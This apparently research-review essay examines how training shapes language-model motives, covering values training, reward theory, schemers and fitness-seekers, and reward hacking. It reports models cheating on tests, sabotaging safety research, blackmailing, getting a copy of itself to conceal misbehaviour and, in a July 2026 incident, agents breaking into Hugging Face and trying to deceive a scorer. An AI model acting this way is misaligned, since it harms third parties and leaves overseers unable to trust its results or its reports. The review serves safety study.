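To test whether giving reasons for rules adds anything to the rules alone, the team wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed sub-rules. Explanations and sub-rules both improved behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify something harmful at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. One would expect this if the explanations had taught the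 model what the rules were for.

Anthropic uses such a document in training, *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. In experiments on how to teach it, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

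An even less similar dataset, in which a user had an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times its size. The assistant faced no temptation itself in these examples, and the model trained on them did better on a broader test of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained directly on artificial temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training examples, so training on the temptations themselves seems to have produced a fairly narrow habit.

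In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

OpenAI had less success with a different kind of document. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the company's experiment on models about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, another on 230,000 about AIs choosing harmful actions, and a third on neither kind. All three then learned maths, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, but had no safety training.

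On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on good actions first. In ordinary conversation, the model trained on good actions and the one trained on harmful actions did not differ consistently, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. In tests where the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made ethical questions more salient to the models.

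The later training may explain much of the difference from the other studies. Li and colleagues followed the documents with conversations that showed the same values, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's later training did nothing comparable to encourage the models to use what the documents had taught them. The documents also differed, since most of OpenAI's were stories or reports about single scenarios. This explanation is incomplete, because stories followed by general conversation training did improve Claude.

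*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related test of the approach on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that the stage of training on conversations reliably instilled the intended traits, including in situations unlike the training examples.

These results suggest that training can attach value to a concept more easily if the model already understands it. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* proposes that a value may be easier to teach if it is common in the text the model first learned from, since the model then only has to learn to point to a concept it already has. Hubinger and colleagues called a similar idea corrigible alignment. Forethought also suggests that training may favour values that a model can state in terms of text it observes directly. Training would then favour a rule such as "add an apology" over honesty,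 much as a bird can respond more easily to a chick's open mouth than to parentage.

### Turner's argument about reward

Developers might choose goals such as honesty and affordability, but the closest counterpart of fitness is the training score itself, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. In 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward doesn't generally produce a system whose main goal is reward.

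His argument is about what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network produces an output and training then changes each parameter θ by:

Δθ = α · R · ∂ log π/∂θ

Here π is the probability that the network gave to that output, R is the reward and α sets the step size. A reward of 2 changes the parameters twice as much as a reward of 1, but the network doesn't normally receive the reward as an input. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the output, even if they didn't involve any thought of reward. Similarly, a gene for liking sweetness could spread without anyone thinking about fitness.

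Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. An agent whose task is to get pizza, for example, would have to give up the pizza for the reward. He limits his claim to methods like the one above, which change a network's behaviour directly and don't train a separate model of its surroundings. But such a method can still produce a network that has learned to plan internally, and nothing in the formula prevents that network from planning for reward.

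One of Turner's reasons was that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. By the time the system learned the concept, it would already have other goals. This resembles Pope's argument that ancestral people lacked the concept of inclusive fitness. It applies to an agent like the one in CoinRun, but not to a language model, which has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this and now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

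### The case that selection favours thinking about the grader

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed what they call the behavioural selection model. It asks which patterns of thinking lead to the actions in training that do most to preserve those patterns. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed:

- A fitness-seeker wants to influence what the model does after training, or wants something closely connected with this, such as reward, for its own sake.
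- A schemer wants the same influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptively aligned network is an example.
- A kludge is a collection of motives that happen to work in training, such as flattering users and writing code that only passes the tests.

If each does as well as possible in training, they all behave the same way there, but they could behave very differently later. A kludge that learned to exploit coding tests might be unable to exploit an unfamiliar grader, while a fitness-seeker would look for a new method.

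The case for fitness-seekers is that they could use one strategy on many tasks. A kludge that flatters users will do badly when a program checks the answer, but a model that aims for whatever each grader rewards can adjust. The opposing argument is that "do well on the test" doesn't specify how to write a program or answer a medical question, just as the rule "win", in Symons's example, doesn't tell a chess program how to play. A model needs most of the same skills with or without the goal of a high score, so having that goal may not make its task much simpler.

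Samuelson and Swinkels found that valuing only the final outcome works best for someone with perfect knowledge, which bears on this disagreement. A capable language model can often work out within minutes how a grader will judge its answer, and training rewards it for successful answers thousands of times. The advantage of separate drives should therefore shrink as models get better at predicting graders. Valuing only the final outcome could then help a model earn more reward, but the gain would be small if good habits already earn nearly all the reward available.

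*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also notes that the model leaves out important influences on motivation. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and AI motives could likewise change after training if systems gain long memories, communicate more with each other or reflect on what they want.

### Cheating for a higher score

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score in a way the designers didn't intend. For instance, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without doing the calculation.

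A model that hacks its reward gets a high score without doing the job its developers wanted. This differs from contraception, which gives people what they want without raising their reproductive fitness, the "score" in natural selection. A closer parallel is the fertility doctors who fathered children by deceiving their patients, because they increased their fitness, whatever their motives. Reward hacking is therefore evidence that training can produce behaviour that follows the score closely, which selection has rarely done with people in modern conditions.

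In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. They trained a model on documents about ways to cheat and then gave it coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with people who had harmful plans and tried to sabotage work on AI safety in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

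The team then tried a version of inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Training rewarded much the same behaviour in both cases, so the rewards alone can't explain why the model turned out differently. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the behaviour. A simple wish for reward also wouldn't explain why a model would help strangers with harmful plans when it got nothing for doing so.

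Cheating remains common in advanced models. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model could complete half the time. The result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating:

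| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates reliable. It also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. If so, the model may have learned to cheat in response to certain kinds of instruction. But someone with a stable goal also acts differently when the instructions change which actions will achieve that goal.

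METR was measuring ability and did not set out to identify motives. A test after training doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so cheating on it can't literally earn the model reward. A model that wanted reward might still cheat because it didn't know whether it was in training. It might also cheat out of habit, or because it thought its task was to pass the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

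An incident in July 2026 shows more clearly what models will do to pass a test. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly interested in understanding how the automatic scorer worked, and much less in stealing answers.

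Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

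This mistake is informative in the same way as the separation tests on animals. If the agents had been following a habit of submitting correct answers, they would have submitted them and succeeded. Instead they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Their behaviour followed what they believed about the scorer, so they were using a representation of it to choose their actions. When one method seemed unlikely to work, they looked for others, which Dretske would have counted as a sign that they represented the outcome.

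It is less clear why the agents wanted to satisfy the scorer. They could have valued a high score, or believed that OpenAI had asked them to pass. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally avoid this, although agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway had little to lose.

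The evidence also has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also studied only agents that had joined in the communication, whose motives may not be typical of all the agents in the test.

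### A goal, a character or a set of habits

There are at least three ways to understand what training has given these models. A model may have a stable goal that it pursues in many situations. It may have adopted a character, such as a helpful assistant or a scheming AI from a story, and do what that character would do. Or it may have many habits, each tied to situations like those in which it learned them. The three predict different responses to a change in the situation:

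| Change | Stable goal | Adopted character | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task | Pursues the same outcome by new means | Does what the character would do | Often fails to carry over |
| A new name or role for the assistant | Little effect | Often a large effect | An effect only if the habit depends on it |
| A choice between the score and the finished job | Consistently favours one | Depends on the character | Repeats what worked in similar cases |

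Researchers have most often tested models on new kinds of task. The cheese experiment and Marks's five extra preferences are evidence against narrow habits, but they are consistent with either a goal or a character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well when the temptations were familiar and worse elsewhere, which looks more like habit. The difference between conversation and agent work in MacDiarmid's model also looks more like habit, although a model deliberately hiding a goal could also behave better where it expected safety checks.

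Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. A person with a settled objection to sabotage would still object if called by another name, so this result supports the idea of a character. The team also found that Claude answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with better training, showed this difference.

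However, a character can have goals of its own. If a model nearly always acts as an honest assistant, its honesty may be as dependable in practice as a goal would be, as long as nothing pushes it out of the role. *From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for studying a model's character describe how it behaves in familiar conditions or explore it informally, and don't collect the evidence that would distinguish between competing explanations of its motives.

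Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether a model chooses the score over the finished job, and apparently nobody has shown that a model trained in the ordinary way reliably does. Some existing tests come close. OpenAI used coding tasks that were impossible to complete, so a model could pass only by cheating. These show whether a model prefers cheating to honest failure, but the model can't choose to do the job properly. For Turner's test, the grader would have to reject a correct program and accept a useless one, and the model would have to know this. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different graders and kinds of work, because a preference that appeared only in coding could be a habit.

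An experiment like the one on rats and sugar pellets would also help. Suppose a model has learned to add chocolate to recipes because reward models give those recipes high scores. Researchers could then train it on documents reporting that reward models now give recipes with chocolate low scores, without giving it any recipes to practise on. If it left out chocolate the next time someone asked for a recipe, it would be using information about reward models to choose its answer. If it kept adding chocolate, it would probably be acting out of habit, provided it had learned the new fact.

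Unlike a rat, a language model that can tell its options apart, as a separation test requires, may also realise that somebody is testing it, which is a difficulty for all these tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that such problems were still easy to see. If a later model showed far fewer of them, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.
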